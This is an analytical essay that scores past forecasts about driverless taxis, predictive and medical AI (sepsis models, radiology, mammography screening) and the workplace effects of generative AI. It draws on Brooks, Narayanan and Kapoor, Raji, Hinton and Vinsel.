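Waymo operated in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix at the start of 2025 and added Austin and Atlanta that year. Miami followed, and in February 2026 Waymo announced that it was inviting its first riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which brought the total to ten cities (Waymo, 2026). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the total at 14 in September, after Denver, San Diego and Tampa were added. In November, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 operating areas, citing the company, while *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gave 15 metropolitan areas. The sources evidently count differently, but Waymo had more than ten cities and far fewer than fifty.

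Waymo's paid rides grew tenfold in under two years, from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. In February the company said it was on track for more than a million a week by the end of the year. In November it still described its service as "over half a million trips each week", in a statement quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). That wording is consistent with some growth, but the California figures also suggest a slowdown. Hubbard puts September's rides there at about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than in April. Waymo will probably miss its target.

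### How safe the cars are

Waymo compares its cars' rate of injury crashes per mile with that of human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas: Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It counts every crash that caused an injury, whoever was at fault. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 270 million miles in those areas with nobody at the wheel.

El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Over 271.3 million miles, the difference is (3.77 − 0.67) × 271.3 = 841 crashes, the number Waymo says it avoided. The company also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. At junctions, its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have been in about 404.

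This is the company's own analysis, and the human rate depends on how many crashes the police record. The distance is also too short for a precise comparison of deaths alone, because Americans suffer only a little over one road death per 100 million miles. But a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, offers some outside support. It used federal crash data and found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% lower than that of human drivers, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. The study cautions that reporting rules differ for people and machines. Only very large reporting differences could explain a gap of that size, though, and Norton's doubt that driverless cars could be safe looks weak for the streets where Waymo operates.

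Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in late 2025. On 18 May 2026 seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company stopped freeway service and recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 vehicles to correct their software. In the same week it suspended all service in Atlanta and three Texas cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026). It began restoring freeway rides on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, as Engadget reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

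The correction didn't hold. In November three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then withdrew from freeways everywhere but kept operating on ordinary streets. Its crash rate per million miles there has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

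Waymo said in May that its cars safely passed construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, so the failures are a tiny fraction of attempts. But a car that enters a work zone at motorway speed can kill several people, and even rare failures will happen regularly in a fleet of thousands. Stilgoe's argument helps to explain where the failures happened. Cones, floods and a police car weaving across the lanes are temporary conditions, some of them improvised by people, and no map made in advance contains them.

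None of this changes the scores for Brooks's taxi predictions, because he didn't mention freeways, and his 2032 prediction explicitly allows a service limited to part of a city.

### Remote helpers and the 2032 prediction

In January 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had expected in 2032 at the earliest. He still didn't count his prediction as wrong, because people help the cars. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) calls this kind of qualification "hemming and hawing", and he uses it when something appears to have arrived earlier than he predicted but, in his view, falls short of what companies had promised.

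In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks describes three kinds of workers who help driverless taxis. Customer agents take calls from passengers. Remote staff send commands to the cars, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers go out to stranded cars, for about $20 a time, to do things like shut a door that a passenger left open. He argues that when companies promised driverless taxis, they meant "level 4" autonomy, in which a car may be confined to certain areas and weather but never needs a person to take over.

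A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much this help can matter. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the confirmation requests piled up, and stopped cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service. Cars that rarely need help on an ordinary day may need it by the hundreds in an emergency, when helpers are hardest to reach. Brooks asks what would happen after an earthquake.

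On ordinary days the cars seem to need much less help than Brooks thought. He wrote that remote staff were believed to intervene "every few miles". The California figures Hubbard reports show 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles, or about one every 206 miles and roughly one every 25 rides. The comparison is imperfect because the figures might leave out any advice a car gets without stopping. The rate was the same in both of the latest quarters, so Waymo isn't obviously reducing it, but advising a car once every 200 miles is still a very different job from driving it.

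The 2018 wording doesn't exclude remote help. Brooks described a driverless taxi service with "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off points, which he said Uber, Lyft and conventional taxis already offered. Most readers would have pictured an empty car coming to collect them, and Waymo sends one. Brooks's better objection is that, in his own experience as a customer, Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house. This bears on the word "arbitrary", but a car that stops a short walk from the door is much closer to the service he dated to 2032 than to the marked stops he expected first.

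Brooks has also relaxed his rule in a case where doing so doesn't change his result. In July 2026 he announced that for the fifty-city prediction he would accept "Waymo style services where a remote human operator can intervene". He wanted to show that Waymo would fall short of fifty cities even on an easier test, which is a legitimate argument. But if the easier test applies to all four predictions, he loses the one for 2032.

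| Prediction | If Waymo counts as driverless | If remote help disqualifies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One city, fixed stops, no earlier than 2021 | Borne out, unless Phoenix's suburbs count as a major city | Borne out |
| Ten cities, no earlier than 2025 | Borne out; Waymo reached ten in 2026 | Borne out |
| Fifty cities, no earlier than 2028 | Open, but very likely to be borne out | Open, but almost certain to be borne out |
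| One city, passengers choose the stops, no earlier than 2032 | Failed, by about eight years | Open |

The qualification about Phoenix refers to a service Waymo opened to the public in the city's suburbs in October 2020, less than three months before Brooks's earliest date. The ten-city verdict leaves out his condition that people also drive the cars at other times. If that condition counts, the event hasn't happened, and he is still right.

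Brooks's fifty-city prediction looks likely to hold. He wrote that Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in 2027. Waymo has reached 15, so it needs to grow only a little more than threefold, but in February it was talking about laying the groundwork for "20+ cities". Several of its service areas include more than one of the 100 biggest cities, since San Jose and Mesa are on that list as well as San Francisco and Phoenix. Counting them separately would bring the total closer to fifty, though probably still well short of it.

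The 2032 prediction is best judged a failure. Brooks was right that companies hid how much human help their cars received, and that this help affects whether the business can make money. But his date would have badly misled anyone who used it to decide whether to train as a taxi driver in San Francisco or invest in a company that leases taxis there.

### Forecasts that win when nothing happens

Of the 18 entries in Brooks's table on cars, 17 can be wrong only if the event happens too soon, because 14 give only an earliest date and three say "not in my lifetime". A forecast of "no earlier than 2021", for example, is still correct if the event never happens. In the remaining entry, he predicts that a major city will ban parking and human drivers from a substantial area no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. He now thinks the 2031 deadline is "in grave danger", since hardly any city has considered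 the idea.

Electric cars show how misleading such a score can be. Brooks predicted that they would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. In 2025 they made up less than 8.5%, so in July 2026 he marked the prediction correct early. He was right about the date, but he also called it "probably wildly optimistic", and anyone who took 2027 as a rough estimate of when electric cars would reach 30% was much too hopeful. Similarly, he correctly predicted that no public freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and there is still no sign of one.

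Brooks recognised the problem in one of his scorecards, where he wrote that he might recolour such predictions as too optimistic if the events still hadn't happened years later. Others have been less careful. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023) listed several of his earliest dates for space travel and concluded that the predictions were accurate because the deadlines had passed.

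Brooks clearly knew something that a person who doubts everything would not. If Waymo counts as driverless, a sceptic who wrote "no earlier than 2050" beside every prediction would be wrong about one city, ten cities and letting passengers choose their stops. Brooks was wrong only about the last. His date for ten cities was also close, since Waymo reached that number about a year after the earliest date he allowed.

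If remote help disqualifies Waymo, none of the four events has happened. Brooks then has a perfect record so far, but so does the imaginary sceptic, so the record can't distinguish careful estimates from a blanket refusal to believe. Disqualifying Waymo therefore supports his 2032 prediction but removes most of the credit he would get for the others.

He deserves that credit because informed people disagreed with him at the time. In his scorecards, Brooks lists 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017, 18 of them for dates up to 2025, and he says none came true. He uses his own strict definition, but even by a lenient one, most were years too early, as were Elon Musk's later promises about robotaxis. Brooks was much more accurate than the companies about how slowly driverless taxis would spread between cities.

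### What he predicted about AI

The AI part of Brooks's 2018 table includes predictions about journalism and fashion as well as technology. Brooks wrote that the technical press would start reporting on the limits of deep learning by 2018, and that the popular press would begin to run stories that "the era of Deep Learning is over" by 2020. The first prediction came true that year, when MIT Technology Review covered Marcus's critique. A few newspaper articles would be enough to make the second come true, even if the articles were mistaken. As a forecast about the technology itself, it would have been wrong, because GPT-3 came out in 2020, and both it and the systems that followed use deep learning.

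Brooks also predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge no earlier than 2023 and no later than 2027. This is one of his few predictions with both an earliest and a latest date, so it would have been wrong if the advance had come too early or too late. He added that somebody was already working on it and that papers about it already existed. He considers the prediction fulfilled by LLMs in 2023, and the key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, had appeared in June 2017.

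Brooks himself describes LLMs as built on deep-learning networks with many more layers, so on a strict reading they are not "beyond" deep learning, and the prediction is open until the end of 2027. On a generous reading, the prediction was that a new kind of AI would take over public attention in those years, which happened.

Asked whether he saw LLMs coming, Brooks answers "No and yes". He had no idea what the new thing would be, and he says he was lucky with the date. At the start of 2023, with ChatGPT already public, he still thought it might be neurosymbolic AI, the approach Marcus favours. He says he was predicting how quickly research ideas, hype and deployment move, not what researchers would invent. That is a reasonable defence, but it limits what anyone can learn from his record about the abilities of a new system.

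Brooks may have judged at least one of his predictions too harshly. He had expected a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't fall into recognisable patterns, with a laboratory version no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. In January 2024 he accepted that ChatGPT had met the condition about patterns. Two years later he called the prediction too optimistic, because language models had no lasting memory beyond their current input. But by then some chatbots could save notes from one conversation and use them in another. This partly meets his condition about long-term context, though it falls short of the continuous learning he wants.

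Brooks's doubts about robots have held up better. He predicted that before 2026 no lab would demonstrate a robot that could find its way around almost any American home, including clutter and steps, and in July 2026 he said none had. He also predicted that before 2028 no machine would be able to help old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and he now thinks it will take much longer. These are again forecasts that come true if nothing happens, but they were not trivial, because companies were promising household humanoids within a few years.

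### The next ten years

In March 2025 Brooks made five new predictions for the period up to 1 January 2036, which he set out in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. One is about quantum computers, and the other four concern cars, robots and AI:

- Waymo and Zoox, which Amazon owns, will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and the rate of human intervention will decide whether they make a profit.
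- Robot hands in practical use will remain "pathetic" compared with human ones, and walking humanoids will stay too unsafe to work close to people unless engineers invent new mechanical systems.
- Researchers will try artificial neurons very different from today's, but no clear winner will emerge.
- The useful language models will be those that can explain which data led to an answer, and companies will compete over the mechanisms that keep them under control.

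These predictions will be harder to score than the 2018 table because "pathetic" and "useful" would each need a measure. The prediction about cars is the clearest, since a large and successful driverless service from any other company would count against it. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". In November the Los Angeles Times reported that Tesla had launched its Cybercab in Austin and that federal regulators had opened an investigation a day later. This is too little evidence to judge the prediction.

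Brooks retired the long tables at the end of July 2026, as he had said in January he would do that year. He explained that the remaining dates were getting sparse and that many technologies had developed in unexpected directions. He first graded seven predictions early, all dated between 2026 and 2028, including the one about fifty cities. That left 19, five of them marked "not in my lifetime". He will still write an update every January and mention each old prediction when it falls due, but readers will have to look through his previous posts to see how he worded and graded the earlier ones.

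## Medical and predictive systems that critics said would not work

While Brooks predicted when technologies that mostly did not exist yet would arrive, other critics argued that many products employers, courts and hospitals were already buying didn't work. Their argument implied that independent tests would keep going badly, especially for software that predicts what people will do or what will happen to them.

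### Snake oil and simple formulas

Narayanan argued in *How to recognize AI snake oil*, a 2019 lecture at MIT, that much of what companies sold as AI did not and could not work. He said that some kinds of AI had made real progress, and that companies were putting the same label on unrelated products.

He divided the uses of AI into perception, judgment and the prediction of social outcomes. Perception tasks, such as recognising a face or reading a medical scan, have a right answer that a program can learn to find with enough data. Judgment tasks, such as spotting hate speech, involve some unavoidable error because reasonable people disagree. He called predicting social outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or an applicant will do well in a job, "fundamentally dubious" because nobody can see the future. He claimed that for these outcomes AI is "not substantially better than manual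 scoring using just a few features". He called this claim falsifiable and said he would change his mind if contrary evidence appeared.

His main evidence was a competition run by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues, using a study that had followed families for years through interviews and home visits. The 457 researchers had about 13,000 pieces of information on each family. They trained their models on families whose outcomes they could see, then predicted the outcomes of the rest. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the average every time. Narayanan said most people expected a score between 0.5 and 0.8. The best models scored far lower, and hardly better than a linear formula with four variables.

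He found the same pattern in criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending from 137 features, was right about 65% of the time, compared with about 67% for a formula using only age and number of previous offences.

These results show that complicated software adds little to a simple formula, not that prediction is useless. Narayanan mentions in his own notes that simple formulas often predict better than experienced professionals, whose judgments of the same case vary. Whether a tool works therefore depends on what it replaces. A court that replaced a judge's unaided guess with COMPAS might gain some accuracy, although the two-feature formula would do just as well and a defendant could check it.

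Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in their 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*. According to the excerpt in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI*, predictive AI doesn't work today and "will likely never work", because human behaviour is hard to predict. They write on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that a 2020 course on the limits of prediction confirmed their hunch, because forecasters had run into strong limits in virtually every attempt they studied to forecast the social world. This evidence is broader than a single competition, though it is the critics' own reading of the literature.

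The 2019 claim is the better one to score because it specifies a comparison, and it has held up so far. The 2024 claim has no date and no standard for "work", so someone defending it could always say that a successful tool was not quite good enough.

Narayanan's clearest success concerns job interviews. In 2019 he used the phrase "an elaborate random number generator" for a product that claimed to judge an applicant's personality from 30 seconds of video. He had no test results, and in a talk transcribed by The Singju Post he said he had only suspected this at the time. An investigative journalist later uploaded copies of one video to a similar tool, including a version with a bookshelf added to the background, and also tested the effect of wearing glasses. The scores changed radically. This shows that they weren't measuring suitability for a job, although a few uploads can't show how the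 tool performs on thousands of applicants.

### Critiques that came after the failure

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors made the broader claim that "deployed AI systems often do not work." In Michigan, for example, a system called MIDAS had falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Raji and her co-authors complained that academics and regulators argued about whether AI was fair or explainable without first asking whether it did its job, and they cited Vinsel on criti-hype.

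Raji and colleagues took 283 cases from a database of over 800 AI incidents and controversies and sorted them by cause. Some systems attempted an impossible task, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others were badly engineered, broke down in conditions their designers didn't foresee, or never had the abilities their sellers claimed. The cases show that failures are varied and can ruin lives, but not how common they are, because the database collects things that went wrong. The claim that AI systems "often" fail is therefore supported only if "often" means "in many cases" rather than "usually".

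Three of their medical examples had already failed publicly before the paper appeared.

| System | When evidence of failure appeared | Critique | What the critique was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video-interview scoring | After 2019 | Narayanan, 2019 | A prediction |
| Forecasts of life outcomes | By 2019 | Narayanan, 2019 | An explanation of that competition, but a prediction about later attempts |
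| IBM's Watson in cancer care | Before 2022 | Raji and colleagues, June 2022 | An explanation |
| COVID-19 imaging models | 2021 | Raji and colleagues, June 2022 | An explanation |
| Epic's first sepsis model | June 2021 | Raji and colleagues, June 2022 | An explanation |

IBM had promoted Watson as a remedy for many problems in health care. Raji and colleagues write that it gave "unsafe and incorrect" cancer recommendations after IBM used invented patients instead of real ones. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, cancelled its Watson project after spending $62 million without results. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to an investment firm. The sale shows that the business had disappointed IBM, but companies also sell useful software that doesn't make enough money. Raji and colleagues allowed that Watson might have been able to do some specific tasks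 well.

The COVID-19 models failed for more basic reasons. A review of machine-learning work on chest scans found 2,212 studies from January to early October 2020. Only 62 were documented well enough to examine closely, and the reviewers judged none of the models fit for use with patients. In 16 of the 62 papers, the comparison group came from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A model trained on adults with COVID-19 and small children without it can score well just by telling adults from children. In 48 of the papers, researchers tested their model only on data from the source it was trained on. Most of these models were hurried research rather than finished products, so their failure is weak evidence about what hospitals were buying.

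It is also evidence against the way Narayanan divided the field. He had put diagnosis from scans among the perception tasks in which AI was already "at or beyond human accuracy", so a reader of his lecture would have expected AI to do well at diagnosing COVID-19 from scans.

### The sepsis model and its successor

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) independently compared the model's scores with which patients developed sepsis in 38,455 past hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

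Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the researchers found 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), yet it raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays. Only 843 of those alerts were right (12%), so staff had to check about eight patients to find one case.

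Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the company identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned partly to recognise patients doctors already suspected had sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong by its own definition, but that this definition wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

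Raji and colleagues classed this as an engineering failure rather than an impossible task. That implies better engineering should be able to fix it, although they didn't state this as a prediction. Epic tried to fix it in 2022 with a new version that uses a different statistical method, addresses the earlier criticisms and lets each hospital tune the model to its own patients.

The new version outperformed the old one at all four American health systems studied in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covered 227,091 patient encounters. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model, which ran silently alongside it. When the new version correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

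At Michigan, though, the model still raises many false alarms. About 41 of every 1,000 patients there develop sepsis. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of them, the model correctly flags about 25 and wrongly flags about 163 others. About 13% of its alerts are correct, hardly better than its predecessor in 2021, but it catches 60% of cases instead of 33%. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. The later study also excluded patients who developed sepsis before the model could give a reliable score, and they made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they are counted as misses, the model catches only about 42% of cases.

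The results also depend on what the researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many studies of such models count each patient once, but staff see a patient's score repeatedly. When Wong and colleagues counted every score over a whole stay, the AUC fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. A hospital had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. We also don't know whether the model saves lives, because the study wasn't designed to measure that.

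The critics' record here is mixed. Raji and colleagues were right to doubt the first model, and right that its problems lay in the engineering. But they also wrote that the disorder of American medical records had made several health-care tasks "practically impossible" for AI, and the second model works moderately well on records from four American health systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction doesn't clearly cover sepsis, since an infection isn't human behaviour. A reader who counts the 2021 failure in their favour anyway would also have to count the 2026 improvement against them.

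The critics' warning that hospitals often start using predictive tools without testing them first has held up well. In August 2025, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using Epic's original model, four years after the Michigan study.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Medical imaging allows a fairer comparison, because an enthusiast made his forecast first. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to Inside Story, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. Two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, were on stage with him, and Gans recalls in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that nobody there objected. Gans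 also distinguishes Hinton's prediction about how well machines would read images from his advice, which assumed that hospitals would then need fewer doctors.

The advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. American hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, 31 more than the year before, and filled 97.6% of them, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026). The company sells radiology software, but it too describes a severe shortage of radiologists. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. The US government expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Jones (2026) reports in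 *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians. Technicians operate the scanners and don't interpret the results, so their shortage is better evidence of the demand for scans than of whether software can read them.

The shortage doesn't mean that the tools have failed. By the start of 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, around three quarters of them for radiology, according to Assodigitale's *L’IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026). But authorisation doesn't show that a device improves patients' health, or even that many hospitals use it.

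The best evidence that such a tool can help comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast-cancer screening in Sweden with 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard practice. In the other group, software estimated the risk in each image, sent it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas. With this help, radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

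A screening programme can find more cancers without helping anyone, if the extra ones would never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore reports the rate of interval cancers, which are those that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The university announced this as fewer missed cancers, but a difference of that size could be chance. The trial was designed to show only that AI support didn't raise the rate by more than 20%, and it ruled out any increase above 18%. Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms.

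Sceptics had reason to doubt earlier claims of this sort. In 2020 Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* reported criticism of a Google study in which AI beat humans at diagnosing breast cancer. Benjamin Haibe-Kains, a computational genomics researcher, said the study read more like an advertisement than science because Google had not released enough detail for anyone to check it. MASAI didn't test Google's program, so its results don't refute his complaint. But anyone who took the complaint to mean that AI wouldn't help with mammograms would have been wrong within six years.

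| Claim | Who made it | Verdict in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals no longer need to train radiologists | Hinton | Failed |
| Deep learning will do better than radiologists by 2021 | Hinton | Failed |
| Deep learning will do better than radiologists by 2026 | Hinton, as a fallback | Failed for radiology as a whole, though software may match some doctors on some images |
| Radiologists will keep their jobs | Sceptics | Borne out |
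| AI won't be much use in reading scans | Sceptics, on the strictest reading | Failed for mammography |

Practising doctors provide the partial exception in the third row. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, the Spanish radiologist Álvaro Palazón says AI is about as good as a general radiologist at reading emergency chest and bone images, but worse than a specialist. He adds that it makes more work than it saves, because it flags harmless features, such as a nipple on a chest X-ray, as possible tumours. MASAI can't show whether software reads images better than a radiologist, since a radiologist still read every image.

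Even software that read scans better than radiologists might not make them redundant. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford, whom Assodigitale quotes, imagines a program that finds 95% of the nodules in lung scans, while radiologists find 90%. A radiologist would still spot some of the nodules the program misses. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of nodules, though their false alarms would also add up. Langlotz expects radiologists who use AI to replace those who don't.

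Other explanations of Hinton's mistake came only with hindsight. Ángel Morales, a radiologist in San Sebastián, told Xataka that Hinton had treated radiology as pattern recognition alone, when radiologists also weigh a patient's history and take responsibility for decisions. José Luis del Cura, who heads a radiology department in the same city, said better imaging had increased the demand for scans. The slow change in the job fits Narayanan and Kapoor's later argument that even useful AI spreads slowly through workplaces.

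Hype critics deserve little credit for the sceptics being right. Narayanan, the only hype critic with a dated statement on the subject, was closer to Hinton's view of what machines could do. People who knew the job had the better argument, because they saw that it involved more than reading images. This evidence doesn't cover the chatbots that doctors and patients now consult, which raise separate questions about accuracy.

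Hinton's advice could look less foolish later. If screening programmes elsewhere cut their reading workload by 44%, as the Swedish one did, and the number of scans stops growing, hospitals will need fewer radiologists for that work. But a student who took his advice in 2016 would have missed a decade of rising pay and plentiful jobs.

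## Generative AI at work: Lee Vinsel's advice and "AI as Normal Technology"

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within months managers were reading that a firm without a plan for generative AI would fall behind. In *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, Vinsel (2023) advised them to slow down. Two years later, Narayanan and Kapoor offered a theory that would explain why this might be safe. They expected the effects of AI to spread over decades.

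### Why Vinsel told managers to pause

Vinsel started from the idea that early stories about a new technology are almost always wrong. He took this from the business professors Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, whose 2019 book *Bubbles and Crashes* argues that technology bubbles depend on such stories. He wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review that business futurists have terrible records because nobody can foresee how people will adopt a tool or use it to exploit others. He also quoted Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If the law holds, a firm that plans to ignore the technology for a decade is likely to be underestimating its effect.

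His main example was forecasts of job losses. Researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania had just estimated how many jobs language models would affect. The critics Gary Smith and Jeffrey Funk pointed out that the estimate used the same government database as a 2016 study by Oxford University and Deloitte, which had predicted that automation would eliminate many jobs by 2030. Seven years later, Vinsel saw no sign of that happening. The example is weaker than it looks, because 2030 was still seven years away. A bad record at predicting job losses is also weak evidence of whether a chatbot can help someone draft a contract.

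Vinsel's other reason was that a bubble distorts the information managers need. Vendors, consultants and industry analysts all gain from excitement, and journalists pass it on. He criticised a Wall Street Journal article that announced a change in office work but mostly reported what executives thought might happen. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said AI would eclipse the agricultural, industrial and internet revolutions combined, and campaigners wanted a six-month ban on training more powerful models. Vinsel thought both distracted managers from what the tools could reliably do that year, which applied his earlier complaint about criti-hype to a purchasing decision.

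Vinsel's practical advice was moderate. He said managers should ask what the evidence shows now and leave aside how the technology might evolve. They could experiment with the public tools, which was cheap and instructive, but they should make workers disclose their use and limit the data they entered. Samsung employees had already leaked confidential material by typing it into ChatGPT.

Vinsel's forecast comes at the end of the article, where he says there is "no evidence that your company will fall behind strategically" if it pauses to plan. Taken literally, this describes the evidence in 2023, but a manager would have read it as a prediction that waiting would do little harm. On a strict reading, firms that held off until 2026 would do no worse than similar firms that rushed to adopt generative AI. On a generous reading, a typical firm could take a year or so to plan and run a few small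 experiments without falling behind its competitors.

Vinsel expected generative AI to follow the pattern in Nicholas Carr's 2004 book *Does IT Matter?*, in which early adopters gain a brief advantage that ends once everyone has the technology. Generative AI would remain in use, like the spreadsheet, which every firm uses but which gives none an advantage over its competitors.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by "normal"

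Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI, though not minor, will spread as electricity and the internet did, with people and institutions in control of it. They contrast this with the idea of AI as an approaching superintelligence.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the process into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, and it may require firms, customs and laws to change. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster invention doesn't remove later delays. Benchmarks measure only the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards memorised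 knowledge, and most of a lawyer's work is hard to test.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main example. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, dynamos hardly affected productivity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The gains came when they redesigned the whole building around the production line, retrained workers and gave them more autonomy, and industries could only learn how to do this by trying.

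The essay states a worldview, but some of its predictions can be scored:

- Transformative economic and social effects will take decades.
- Diffusion will stay slow where mistakes are costly, as in medicine.
- A growing share of people's work will consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it.
- AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.
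- Nor will it do meaningfully better at persuading people to act against their own interests.

None of these predictions requires progress in AI to slow down, so the benchmark results that counted against Marcus don't count against Narayanan and Kapoor. They say that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view.

New evidence has challenged the prediction about persuasion. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The essay had already discounted experiments of this kind, arguing that people often give to charity willingly. The prediction still stands as worded, but it rested on a broader belief that people already persuade nearly as well as is possible, and that belief now looks doubtful.

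### How the thesis has changed

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reduced their thesis to the causal claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so society has many chances to shape them. They called this "a very weak claim" and said many readers found it almost tautological. It may be a useful way to think, but no outcome would count against it. The same is true of Narayanan's answer on the future of labour in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference: "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same."

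The guide contains one claim with a date. When people asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look pretty much like 2025. Scoring this claim will require choosing a measure, because employment figures can stay ordinary even in a year of extraordinary news.

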